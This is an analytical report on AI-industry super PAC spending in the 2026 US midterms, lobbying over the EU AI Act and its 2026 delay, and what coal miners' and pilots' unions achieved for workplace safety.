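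OpenAI says it stayed out of the midterms and that the Brockmans gave personally. But the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reported that the company's global policy chief helped conceive the network. Many OpenAI employees objected to the donations, and Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

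Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, lead Public First. Much of its money passes through Public First Action, an advocacy nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) states that the recipients cannot use either gift to influence any candidate's election. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that the company disclosed this restriction only after a journalist asked whether the first gift broke the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to one of the network's super PACs.

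Even with the restriction, Anthropic's donations may have let Public First spend more on elections. An advocacy nonprofit must usually spend less than half its money on politics. Public First Action claimed it had raised $80 million by the end of June, including Anthropic's first $20 million. If it spent only the other $60 million, it could put almost $30 million into elections. Adding Anthropic's $40 million for public education would raise total spending to $100 million and the election limit to almost $50 million, even though none of Anthropic's money went to a campaign.

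| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
| Affiliated nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Money raised, by its own account | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026 |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
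| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

### Why the totals differ

In January 2026 Leading the Future claimed that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million, but the super PAC's federal filing showed $50.3 million. By April it claimed more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the money not shown in the filing may have gone to the nonprofit Build American AI, and some may have been pledged but not yet paid. NDTV Profit describes the $140 million as "committed", and Brockman's withdrawal shows that donors don't always pay what they plan to.

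Adding up every committee's payments counts some dollars twice, because committees also pay each other. According to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*, Leading the Future's main super PAC had paid out $52 million by mid-October, $47 million of it to other committees. Most of that $47 million went to Think Big and American Mission, which spent it on advertisements.

The networks' own spending totals come to about $117 million, but White's tracker shows only $79 million from AI super PACs in House and Senate races. The tracker excludes state elections and "issue ads", in which a nonprofit praises or criticises a politician without telling people how to vote. Public First Action, for example, ran ads asking people to call Representative Josh Gottheimer and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". Such ads may explain much of Public First's $63 million, since its nonprofit had passed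 only about $24 million to its super PACs, according to filings examined in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026).

Both networks concealed some financial information. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calls it ironic that Public First demands transparency from AI companies while hiding most of its own donors. Leading the Future's super PAC names its donors, but the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports a watchdog's allegation that this broke disclosure rules.

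### The Alex Bores primary

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who was running in a Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. The network spent about $8 million against him. Groups that favour AI safety rules spent more than $19 million supporting him, including about $13 million from Public First's Democratic arm and $3.3 million from a committee funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen. Based on figures in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the Leading the Future and Public First networks spent $50.7 million on all primaries, 42% of it on this race.

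An early advertisement attacked Bores over AI policy, arguing that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Other advertisements criticised him for having worked at the data company Palantir and for taking donations from its employees. Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale had donated to Leading the Future's network, so the network probably chose this attack to sway Democratic voters.

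Bores lost on 23 June 2026 with about 35% of the vote, against 39% for Micah Lasher, another state legislator. Leading the Future could say that it had beaten a prominent advocate of AI regulation, although Lasher had been the favourite from the start. The retiring congressman and Governor Kathy Hochul endorsed Lasher, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave at least $10 million to support him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores.

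Others argue that the attack helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him close to winning (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). Calvin has an interest in this explanation because Encode campaigns for AI safety laws, but betting odds give it some support. On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores's chance rose from 10% when the attacks began to 31% the day before the vote. Lasher's also rose, from 61% to 68%, as other candidates faded, but Bores's share of the two men's combined odds went from 14% to 31%.

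The odds reflect the combined effect of the attack, the press coverage and the $19 million spent on Bores's behalf, so they can't be used to measure the effect of the attack alone. They still make it hard to argue that Leading the Future had a large p₁, the amount by which a campaign changes the chance of an outcome.

Even if the money did defeat Bores, changing who holds that seat may have little effect on AI policy. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a national moratorium on building data centres, and in his victory speech he promised not to take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies". The attack would therefore have had to influence policy mainly by frightening other politicians. One possible sign that it did is that Transformer reported, shortly after the first advertisements, that Hochul was considering a weaker RAISE Act, but she was also under direct pressure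 from industry lobbyists. Legislators who quietly drop a bill leave little evidence, so the deterrent effect could be larger than it looks. The attack also mobilised the other side. Public First Action claimed to have raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, which its organisers attributed to the backlash.

### A win in Illinois

Leading the Future counts Melissa Bean's Democratic nomination in Illinois in March 2026 as a success. Bean, a former congresswoman, was running for her old seat in a crowded field, and AI-backed groups spent about $1 million supporting her. AP's *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026) reports that Vlasto praised her for recognising the need for a national framework. Her primary is a better example than Bores's of how spending might change a vote in Congress, because the winner agreed with the network's main demand.

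It is unclear whether the money decided the race, since a former member of Congress starts with experience and a known name. In another Illinois primary held the same day, Think Big spent more than $1 million on Jesse Jackson Jr., also a former member of Congress, and he lost. Jackson had pleaded guilty in a fraud scandal, and Public First's Democratic arm spent about $1 million against him, so the two races are not directly comparable.

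### Advertisements that leave out AI

Most of the advertisements did not mention AI. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that Leading the Future's money had funded advertisements praising a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also used pro-Trump or anti-Trump messages depending on the audience. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports the same pattern in a separate library of more than 175 advertisements compiled by the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry.

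Both networks may have left AI out of their advertisements because an advertisement has to win a particular race, and voters in most primaries cared more about Trump or the cost of living. The networks didn't need voters to think about AI as long as the candidates knew who had helped them. The unpopularity of the industry's position could also explain why its network avoided the subject, since an advertisement promoting that position would have lost its candidate votes. But this doesn't explain why Public First left out AI too, even though polls showed wide support for stricter rules.

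A drawback of this tactic is that when a candidate wins after a campaign about Trump, other legislators don't learn whether voters support the network's AI policy.

### The November results

Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 congressional races, or 85%, with two still uncalled when NDTV Profit reported the count. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17, or 59%. These rates mostly reflect which candidates each network chose. For example, a network that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 40% chance would get about 41 winners on average (38 + 3.2), even if its money had no effect.

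Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats. A few days before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million, its largest sum in a competitive race, on Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost to that opponent, Democrat Annie Andrews, in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Two Republican House candidates, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, also lost after American Mission spent more than $500,000 on each.

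Supporting a likely winner can still buy access, which is useful to a network that mainly wants to block or weaken bills. But donors can't count on the candidate to take their side. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and Donalds then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

Public First probably did more to change who writes AI law. The winning candidates it backed included Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI Act. Both bring experience with AI legislation that few members of Congress have. Nobody has estimated whether they would have won without its support.

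### What the exit polls support

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and on the same day voters chose to restrict data centres in almost every local ballot measure on the issue. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

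These figures are good evidence that AI had become unpopular and that voters connected it with politics, but they don't show that AI decided the election. A voter can call several issues "major", and the economy, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher than AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reported that most Republican voters opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted Republican. The president's party also usually loses seats in a midterm.

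A survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026 gives somewhat better evidence of an effect on votes. Opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics (Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*). But the survey can't rule out that people who already preferred the Democrats for other reasons adopted the party's view of data centres.

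Opposing data centres is also different from supporting laws on catastrophic AI risk. When opponents in the survey explained their reasons in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. A legislator could satisfy most of these voters by limiting construction, without voting for any rule on how developers test their models.

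The results are also weak evidence of what AI money can achieve in a close race, because both networks largely stayed out of close races in November. They may have expected that being labelled as industry-backed would hurt their candidates. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to fear voters more than pro-AI spending from now on. If he is right, the networks' money will be less useful as a threat.

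### What unions spent

No reliable figure exists for what unions spent on AI as an election issue, because federal reports name the candidate a committee supported or opposed but not the issue. The clearest link between unions and election spending on AI is Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that two Democratic operatives founded in June 2026 to oppose Leading the Future. Its website lists union members among its backers, but that doesn't show that any union gave it money. The group spent $285,000 supporting Bores and more than $1 million opposing Flint and Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, who both lost, according to Jenkins and UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

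## The EU AI Act: lobbying from first draft to delay

The European Union adopted a general AI law in 2024, while lobbyists in Washington were still arguing over whether to have one. Lobbyists in Brussels kept lobbying after the law passed, first over the guidance that explains it and then over the dates when it takes effect.

Three institutions make EU laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a text. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the 27 national governments, amend it and negotiate a common version in private. A company that can't persuade the Commission can try again with members of Parliament or with its own government.

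The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft banned a few practices and put the heaviest duties on makers of "high-risk" systems, who would have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The label covers AI for listed uses such as hiring, lending and policing, and AI that keeps products such as lifts, toys and medical devices safe.

### OpenAI and the high-risk label

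The 2021 draft left out general-purpose models, which can be used both to write poems and to rank job applicants. In 2022 national governments considered extending high-risk duties to them. OpenAI objected in a white paper sent to EU officials that September. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023). Microsoft and Google had likewise argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply a model to a high-risk use, not on those that build it. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, contrasted such lobbying with OpenAI's public calls for stronger guardrails.

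The text then moved in OpenAI's direction. In December 2022 the Council still wanted to apply some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that customers might use in high-risk ways. In June 2023 Parliament proposed a separate, shorter list of duties for "foundation models", the large models that developers build other products on. Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts* concludes that the lobbying succeeded. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights said OpenAI "got what they asked for", according to International Business Times.

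That match is weak evidence of OpenAI's influence. The 2021 draft had not called such models high-risk either, and two much larger companies wanted the same thing. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 also gave legislators their own reason to write separate rules. OpenAI replied that it had commented at the request of EU policymakers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act*. If so, the white paper fits Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying as free help for officials, although a company would probably describe its lobbying that way even if it were not true.

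Critics of the companies also got some of what they wanted. In April 2023, more than 50 researchers and organisations argued that the Act should cover general-purpose models throughout their development, and that developers should not be able to escape responsibility with a disclaimer. The Future of Life Institute had also lobbied to bring these models into the Act. Parliament's text put binding duties on developers of these models, which the Commission's draft had not done.

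### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and three governments

Those duties nearly disappeared in the last weeks of negotiation. Mistral, a Paris start-up founded in April 2023, and Aleph Alpha, a German developer, argued that the law should regulate applications rather than models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral and held a stake in it. In November 2023 Reuters reported on a joint paper in which France, Germany and Italy backed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, with no penalties at first. Yoshua Bengio was among the researchers who publicly urged governments to accept binding rules instead.

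The compromise of December 2023 kept binding rules. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, have a policy for respecting copyright and summarise its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

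The three governments therefore lost their main demand but won some smaller ones. Developers that release their models openly, as Mistral often did, are exempt from most of the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Companies can use a code of practice to show that they comply. The model rules applied from August 2025 but the fines only from August 2026, which gave developers the penalty-free start that the joint paper had proposed.

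The evidence of influence is better here than in OpenAI's case because two governments changed position. France and Germany accepted the Council's text in December 2022, before Mistral existed, but opposed binding rules for AI models a year later. However, a government that wants a national AI champion may not need much persuading, so it is uncertain how much the companies contributed to the change.

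### The code of practice

The Act requires developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but doesn't explain how. The Commission's AI Office asked independent experts to write a code of practice setting out the details, and nearly 1,000 companies, academics and campaign groups took part. Bengio chaired one of the working groups on safety.

The second draft of the code, of December 2024, required developers to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third made this optional. The final code, published in July 2025, names four risks that every signatory must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Digital-rights groups protested. Companies had wanted a shorter list, but drafters could have reached the same result without company pressure if they took "systemic risk" to mean catastrophe,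 since other parts of the Act deal with discrimination.

Industry was less successful on outside testing, which Google had criticised. The final code still requires independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer looks for qualified evaluators and finds none.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that model developers had workshops with the drafters that were closed to other participants. The AI Office published the drafts but not most participants' comments, so outsiders can rarely trace a change in the text to a participant's request.

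OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The European rules may explain part of the improvement that the Future of Life Institute found in developers' safety frameworks.

### The digital omnibus

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. On 19 November the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending the Act before most of its high-risk rules had taken effect. EU leaders had been calling since 2024 for a "simplification revolution" in regulation generally, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*.

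The table compares what industry groups asked for with what they got. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) quotes the technology groups' requests. The other requests come from position papers by two German groups, the employers' federation BDA (*AI at work*, 2026) and the machine builders' association VDMA. The last column is based on the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

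| Subject | Act of 2024 | Industry request | Commission proposal | Adopted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Duties from August 2026 | Wait until 12 months after standards are ready | 6 months after support is ready, December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | Duties from August 2027 | Same | 12 months after support is ready, August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
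| Systems whose makers judge them exempt from the high-risk rules | Public registration | Abolish | Abolish | Registration with fewer details |
| Sensitive personal data used to detect bias | High-risk systems, if strictly necessary | Allow for all AI | All AI, if necessary | All AI, if strictly necessary |
| AI safety components in machinery | Under the Act | Move to machinery law | No change | Moved to machinery law |
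| Telling workers about high-risk AI | Duty from August 2026 | Delete | Keep, but delay | Kept, from December 2027 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Employers must ensure it | Delete the duty | Governments encourage it | Employers must support it, with no set level |

The change to the registration rule is the clearest example of lobbying influence. A company may decide for itself that a system on the high-risk list is harmless, and the public register was meant to discourage abuse of that freedom. The lobby group Dot Europe, whose members include large technology companies, asked the Commission to drop registration for these systems, and the Commission did so, as William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) shows clause by clause. Delays to technical standards cannot explain the change, because companies do not need those standards to register. However, the Commission was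 already looking for paperwork to cut and might have dropped this rule without being asked.

Parliament and the Council then restored the registration requirement in their deal of 7 May 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reports that the deal also restored the "strict necessity" test for sensitive data. However, companies no longer have to publish a short summary of why they consider a system exempt.

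The delay is weaker evidence of lobbying's influence. The Commission proposed that the duties apply a set number of months after the supporting material was ready, a formula similar to the one DigitalEurope and CCIA had proposed. But regulators who knew that the standards were late could easily have arrived at such a formula themselves. The Commission would have decided when the material was ready (Borg Bugeja, 2026, *Digital Omnibus On AI Proposal*). Legislators replaced the formula with fixed dates, so slow work on standards cannot by itself postpone the duties again.

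Some requests failed. Meta wanted the EU to pause the whole Act, but the rules on general-purpose models kept their 2025 start date. CCIA complained that the proposal did not raise the computing threshold for systemic risk (Euronews, 2025), and the final law's explanatory recitals don't mention the threshold. The delay therefore affected protection against deployment harm much more than protection against catastrophic risk.

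The omnibus also tightened some rules, banning AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, after a scandal involving xAI's Grok. Parliament approved the package on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reported. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

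### What the campaign groups' figures show

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimate that the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. Both groups campaign for limits on corporate lobbying, so high figures help their case, but they took the data from the EU transparency register, where lobbyists report their own spending. Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending* gives a figure of €73 million for large technology companies alone. Both totals cover lobbying on all EU law, including privacy and competition, so they don't show how much companies spent on the AI Act.

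The two groups also calculated that 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business and 16% with non-governmental organisations. *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes a campaigner who described a consultation where only one of the 11 or 12 participants came from civil society. These figures are good evidence of unequal access, but they don't show that the meetings changed the text.

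Their comparison of requests with clauses is more useful because readers can check it. But they chose which clauses to compare and left out the requests that failed. They also used the Commission's proposal, before Parliament and the Council restored some of the protections. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* reports that Apple, TikTok, DigitalEurope and others rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's claims, while Google and Meta did not respond.

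### How machinery left the Act

The campaign over machinery probably had a larger effect than the better-known lobbying by US companies. VDMA wanted AI in machines to fall under the EU's machinery law instead of the Act's high-risk rules, to avoid what it called double regulation. The Commission's proposal did not change machinery law. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, argued for VDMA's position at an industrial fair in Hanover, and some members of Parliament also supported it.

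On 23 April 2026, national governments still rejected weaker rules for industrial AI, according to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026). Talks broke down on 29 April, but a week later the governments accepted weaker rules for machinery. DIGITALEUROPE, which had lobbied for the change, called it a major win in *AI omnibus* (2026) and estimated that a typical small manufacturer would save up to €600,000 in the first year. Medical device makers wanted similar relief but did not get it.

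The order of events is stronger evidence of influence than similar wording would be. VDMA asked for a specific exemption that was missing from the proposal, gained a powerful ally in Merz, and got the exemption after governments had refused it. It is harder to tell whether Merz acted because of VDMA or because machine building is a large German industry. VDMA did not get everything it wanted. Legislators rejected its narrower definition of a safety component and ordered the Commission to write AI safety requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

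Unions had opposed the move. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, wrote to one of Parliament's negotiators that product safety law alone could not deal with the risks of AI. In a statement reposted in EAKL's *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections* (2026), the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) argued that the Act already had ways to avoid duplication. The final regulation's recitals support this, listing three existing provisions that let manufacturers combine their paperwork.

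In Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers*, ETUC describes a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. It warns that workers could lack equivalent protection until 2028. But other products with high-risk AI also have until August 2028 to comply, so machinery falls behind only if the Commission is late or writes weaker requirements. ETUC also fears that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude such brakes. That fear has little basis in the adopted text, which covers components intended to prevent risks to health and safety.

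### The duty to tell workers

Unions' most direct gain in the Act is Article 26(7), which requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. The Commission's 2021 draft had no such duty. In 2023 Parliament proposed that employers consult workers' representatives "with a view to reaching an agreement". Negotiators reduced this to a duty to inform, so the article gives workers no right to bargain over the system or refuse it.

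BDA asked legislators to delete even this. It argued that a 2002 EU directive and national laws already require employers to inform and consult staff, so the article only adds bureaucracy. The argument is stronger in Germany, where works councils can block monitoring software, than in countries with weaker councils. The directive also exempts many small employers, whereas Article 26(7) applies to employers of any size and covers individual workers as well as their representatives.

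Legislators kept the article but postponed it by 16 months, along with the other high-risk duties. National laws still apply in the meantime. Cuatrecasas' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that Spain already requires employers to give workers' representatives information about algorithms, and that Portugal requires employers to inform affected workers individually. ETUC now wants a separate EU law on AI at work. Its deputy general secretary, Isabelle Schömann, said the AI Act "did little" to protect workers' rights as AI spread through workplaces, according to industriAll Europe.

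### Did the delay make the law safer?

The case for delay is that the Act's requirements are too general to follow without technical standards. For example, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and a standard would specify how to measure it. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies. Without one, careful companies have to guess, and inspectors in different countries may disagree. Many countries had also failed to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the delay was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, thought the original date was practically impossible to meet.

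Critics reply that some systems will now escape the law altogether. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that hiring software sold before December 2027 could stay outside it indefinitely. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model and applies to users as well as makers. An employer could therefore buy an unchanged hiring program in 2029 and apparently have no duty under the Act to tell its workers. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of Parliament, warned that companies would have a reason to release their riskiest systems early.

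Frequent software updates may limit the exemption, but a company that wants to keep it has a reason to avoid major improvements. The missing standards justify giving companies more time, but not a permanent exemption. Legislators could have set a later deadline for older systems, as they did for those intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

Some critics of the Act, by contrast, think the changes did too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the high-risk rules excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", because Brussels only gained time. Companies that share this view have until December 2027 to seek further cuts. Work on the standards continues, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, and if they are late again, companies can use the same argument for delay.

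## Coal mines and airline cockpits: what unions did for safety

The EU rule requiring employers to tell workers about high-risk AI doesn't apply until December 2027, so it is too early to know whether such rules make anyone safer. Coal mining and commercial aviation, however, have decades of injury and accident records. In both industries, unions campaigned for safety while they also had jobs and pay to protect.

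### A strike against the union's wishes

In November 1968, an explosion in a coal mine at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which inspects US mines, describes the disaster in *Federal Coal Mine and Safety Act of 1969* as a trigger for reform after years of deaths and growing awareness of black lung, an incurable disease caused by breathing coal dust. The disease became more common as larger machines produced more dust.

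From 1942 to 1968, officials of the United Mine Workers of America (UMWA), the main miners' union, ignored miners who asked them to get black lung recognised as a disease, according to e-WV, an online encyclopedia of West Virginia. The union's president, Tony Boyle, agreed in 1968 to support recognition in state law, but many miners had lost patience with him. After the Farmington mine disaster, he had seemed to side with the coal company rather than the victims, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *Against UMWA Wishes, Raleigh Co. Miners Protest to Have Black Lung Recognized*.

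Miners therefore organised without their leaders. In Fayette County they formed the Black Lung Association with help from doctors and activists. On 18 February 1969, 282 miners in neighbouring Raleigh County walked off the job against the union's wishes, demanding compensation for black lung instead of higher wages. When a committee of the state's lower house then produced a weak bill, all of West Virginia's coal miners, more than 40,000 people, stopped work. Hundreds went to the capitol, and legislators passed a stronger bill, according to e-WV. This sequence suggests the strike made a large difference, because the committee had produced only a weak bill before the strike spread across the state.

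Congress passed the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act later that year. According to e-WV, coal companies had successfully lobbied to weaken earlier laws, including one that President Truman reluctantly signed after a 1951 explosion killed 119 miners in Illinois. The new Act required four inspections a year at every underground mine, let inspectors shut mines down, limited dust in the air and compensated miners disabled by black lung. The strike's effect on the federal law is harder to isolate, because the Farmington disaster had already put Congress under pressure. The strike probably mattered most for the black lung provisions, since an explosion gives legislators little reason to compensate people for a lung disease.

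The Act did not end black lung, and cases rose again in the 21st century. But large mine disasters became much rarer.

### Did union mines have fewer injuries?

A union can help pass a safety law that protects union and non-union miners equally. *Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) compared union and non-union mines under the same federal law to test whether a union also makes its own mine safer. It combined injury reports with government records of which mines had a union, covering 2,635 underground mines between 1993 and 2010. The share of mines with a union fell from 18.4% to 8.9% over that period.

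Union mines tended to be larger and older, so simply comparing them with non-union mines would have been misleading. Morantz used a statistical model for counts of rare events, which estimates how many injuries to expect at a mine given the hours its miners work. To estimate the difference associated with having a union, the model adjusted for the mine's size, age, productivity, location, mining method, and recent injuries and penalties.

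| Type of injury | How easily it goes unreported | Estimated difference at union mines |
|---|---|---|
| Non-traumatic, such as strains that build up over time | Most easily | 35% more |
| All reported injuries | Fairly easily | 15% more |
| Traumatic, such as fractures, burns and amputations | Less easily | 24% fewer |
| Deaths | Almost never | 65% fewer |

The figures for traumatic injuries and deaths are uncertain. Morantz estimates that union mines had 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29% to 83% fewer deaths. The range for deaths is wide because only 353 miners died in the mines she studied, 75 of them at union mines.

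Union mines recorded more minor injuries but fewer deaths, most likely because union miners report more of the injuries they suffer. Suppose 100 miners at each of two mines strain their backs. At the non-union mine 50 report it, while the others fear for their jobs or don't think it counts as a work injury. At the union mine 70 report it. The union mine then appears to have 40% more back injuries, although the true number is the same. A company can't hide a death in this way. Some union miners may also exaggerate minor injuries, which would produce the same pattern.

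Incident reports from AI companies could mislead regulators in the same way. A developer whose staff feel free to report problems could look more dangerous than one whose staff keep quiet.

Morantz's results don't prove that unions prevented the deaths. Union miners may have been more experienced, and she had no data on experience at individual mines. It's also unclear how the choice to unionise biases her estimates of the unions' effect. They would be too low if miners are more likely to form a union where the work is dangerous, but too high if the companies that neglect safety are also the best at keeping unions out.

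Morantz tried to get around this problem by following the 164 mines that gained or lost a union. Deaths were still much lower under a union, but the difference in traumatic injuries nearly disappeared and was no longer statistically significant. She gives this test little weight because more than half of these mines had also gone through a major disruption, such as a change of owner or a collapse in output. Her caution is reasonable, but without this test, the evidence that unions reduce traumatic injuries rests on comparing different mines. Other researchers also can't check the results from her files, because the agency that supplied the union records does not let her share them.

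### Why older studies found the opposite

Most studies of the 1970s found no safety benefit from unions, and some found that union mines were more dangerous. In a 1984 study that Morantz reviews, Appleton and Baker compared 213 mines in eastern Kentucky and western Virginia in 1978 and found that union mines had more injuries of all kinds, including relatively serious ones. They suggested that the cause might be the union's system for allocating jobs or lower motivation among its members. A National Research Council study of 1978–80 found no relationship between unions and safety after adjusting for mine size and differences in reporting.

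Critics pointed out that Appleton and Baker had used data from a single year and less than a tenth of the country's mines. But when Morantz applied a similar method to her own data, she still found a benefit from unions, so the method can't fully explain why the studies disagree. Unions may have done little for safety in the 1970s and more later. In her data, the difference in traumatic injuries between union and non-union mines was small and uncertain before 1999 and more than 30% afterwards.

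Morantz thinks the most likely reason is that the UMWA needed years to train people who could use the rights it had won. In 1978 alone, there were 414 strikes at mines like those she studied, which left little room for cooperation on safety. After Rich Trumka became president in 1982, the union spent more on training its safety committees. The timing fits her explanation, but she calls the evidence scant. If she is right, a union that wins a say over a dangerous technology may not make it safer for another decade or two.

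### What a safety committee can do

The UMWA has a health and safety committee at each mine. Its members inspect the mine themselves, train other miners and accompany federal inspectors. Because they work there every day, they can show an inspector where the roof is weak or the ventilation fails. They also follow the company's appeals against an inspector's findings. In extreme cases, the union's contract with coal operators has allowed the committee to close a hazardous section of the mine, so the decision doesn't depend on a manager who would lose production.

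An individual miner can also refuse a task that he reasonably believes is dangerous, and federal law forbids companies to punish miners for reporting hazards. Non-union miners have these rights too, but a miner fired for using them may wait months for a remedy. A union can challenge the firing for him and deter the company from trying it. This protection also helps prevent injuries, because miners who are less afraid to report faults give the company a chance to repair them.

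Extra government inspections probably don't explain most of the safety benefit of unions. In separate research, Morantz found that federal inspectors examined union mines more intensively, but this difference was smaller at large mines, where unions were associated with the biggest fall in serious injuries. She found no clear reduction in traumatic injuries at the smallest mines, perhaps because a small workforce struggles to staff a committee and send someone on every inspection.

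California's SB 53 provides only part of such a system for AI companies. It protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, but it does not let employees accompany an inspector or stop a training run.

### The third seat in the cockpit

Airline pilots also argued that their presence kept people safe, but this claim was harder to separate from their interest in having jobs. For decades the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest US pilots' union, wanted three crew members in the cockpits of large airliners.

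In *World* (1981), a staff magazine of the Federal Aviation Administration, the agency's historian Nick Komons traced the dispute to the 1940s. After a series of crashes, regulators decided in 1948 to require a flight engineer on four-engine airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds. Komons noted that the lack of an engineer had caused none of the crashes. The rule also did not cover the lighter DC-4, the aircraft involved in most of them.

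Jets made the issue more urgent for pilots because one Boeing 707 could do the work of three older propeller aircraft. ALPA demanded that a trained pilot occupy the third seat, which mechanics from a rival union held at many airlines. American Airlines avoided a strike by keeping the mechanic in the cockpit and adding a third pilot, who sat behind the others with nothing to do. Several other airlines did the same. People in the industry called this fourth crew member the "featherbird", after featherbedding, the practice of keeping workers an employer doesn't need.

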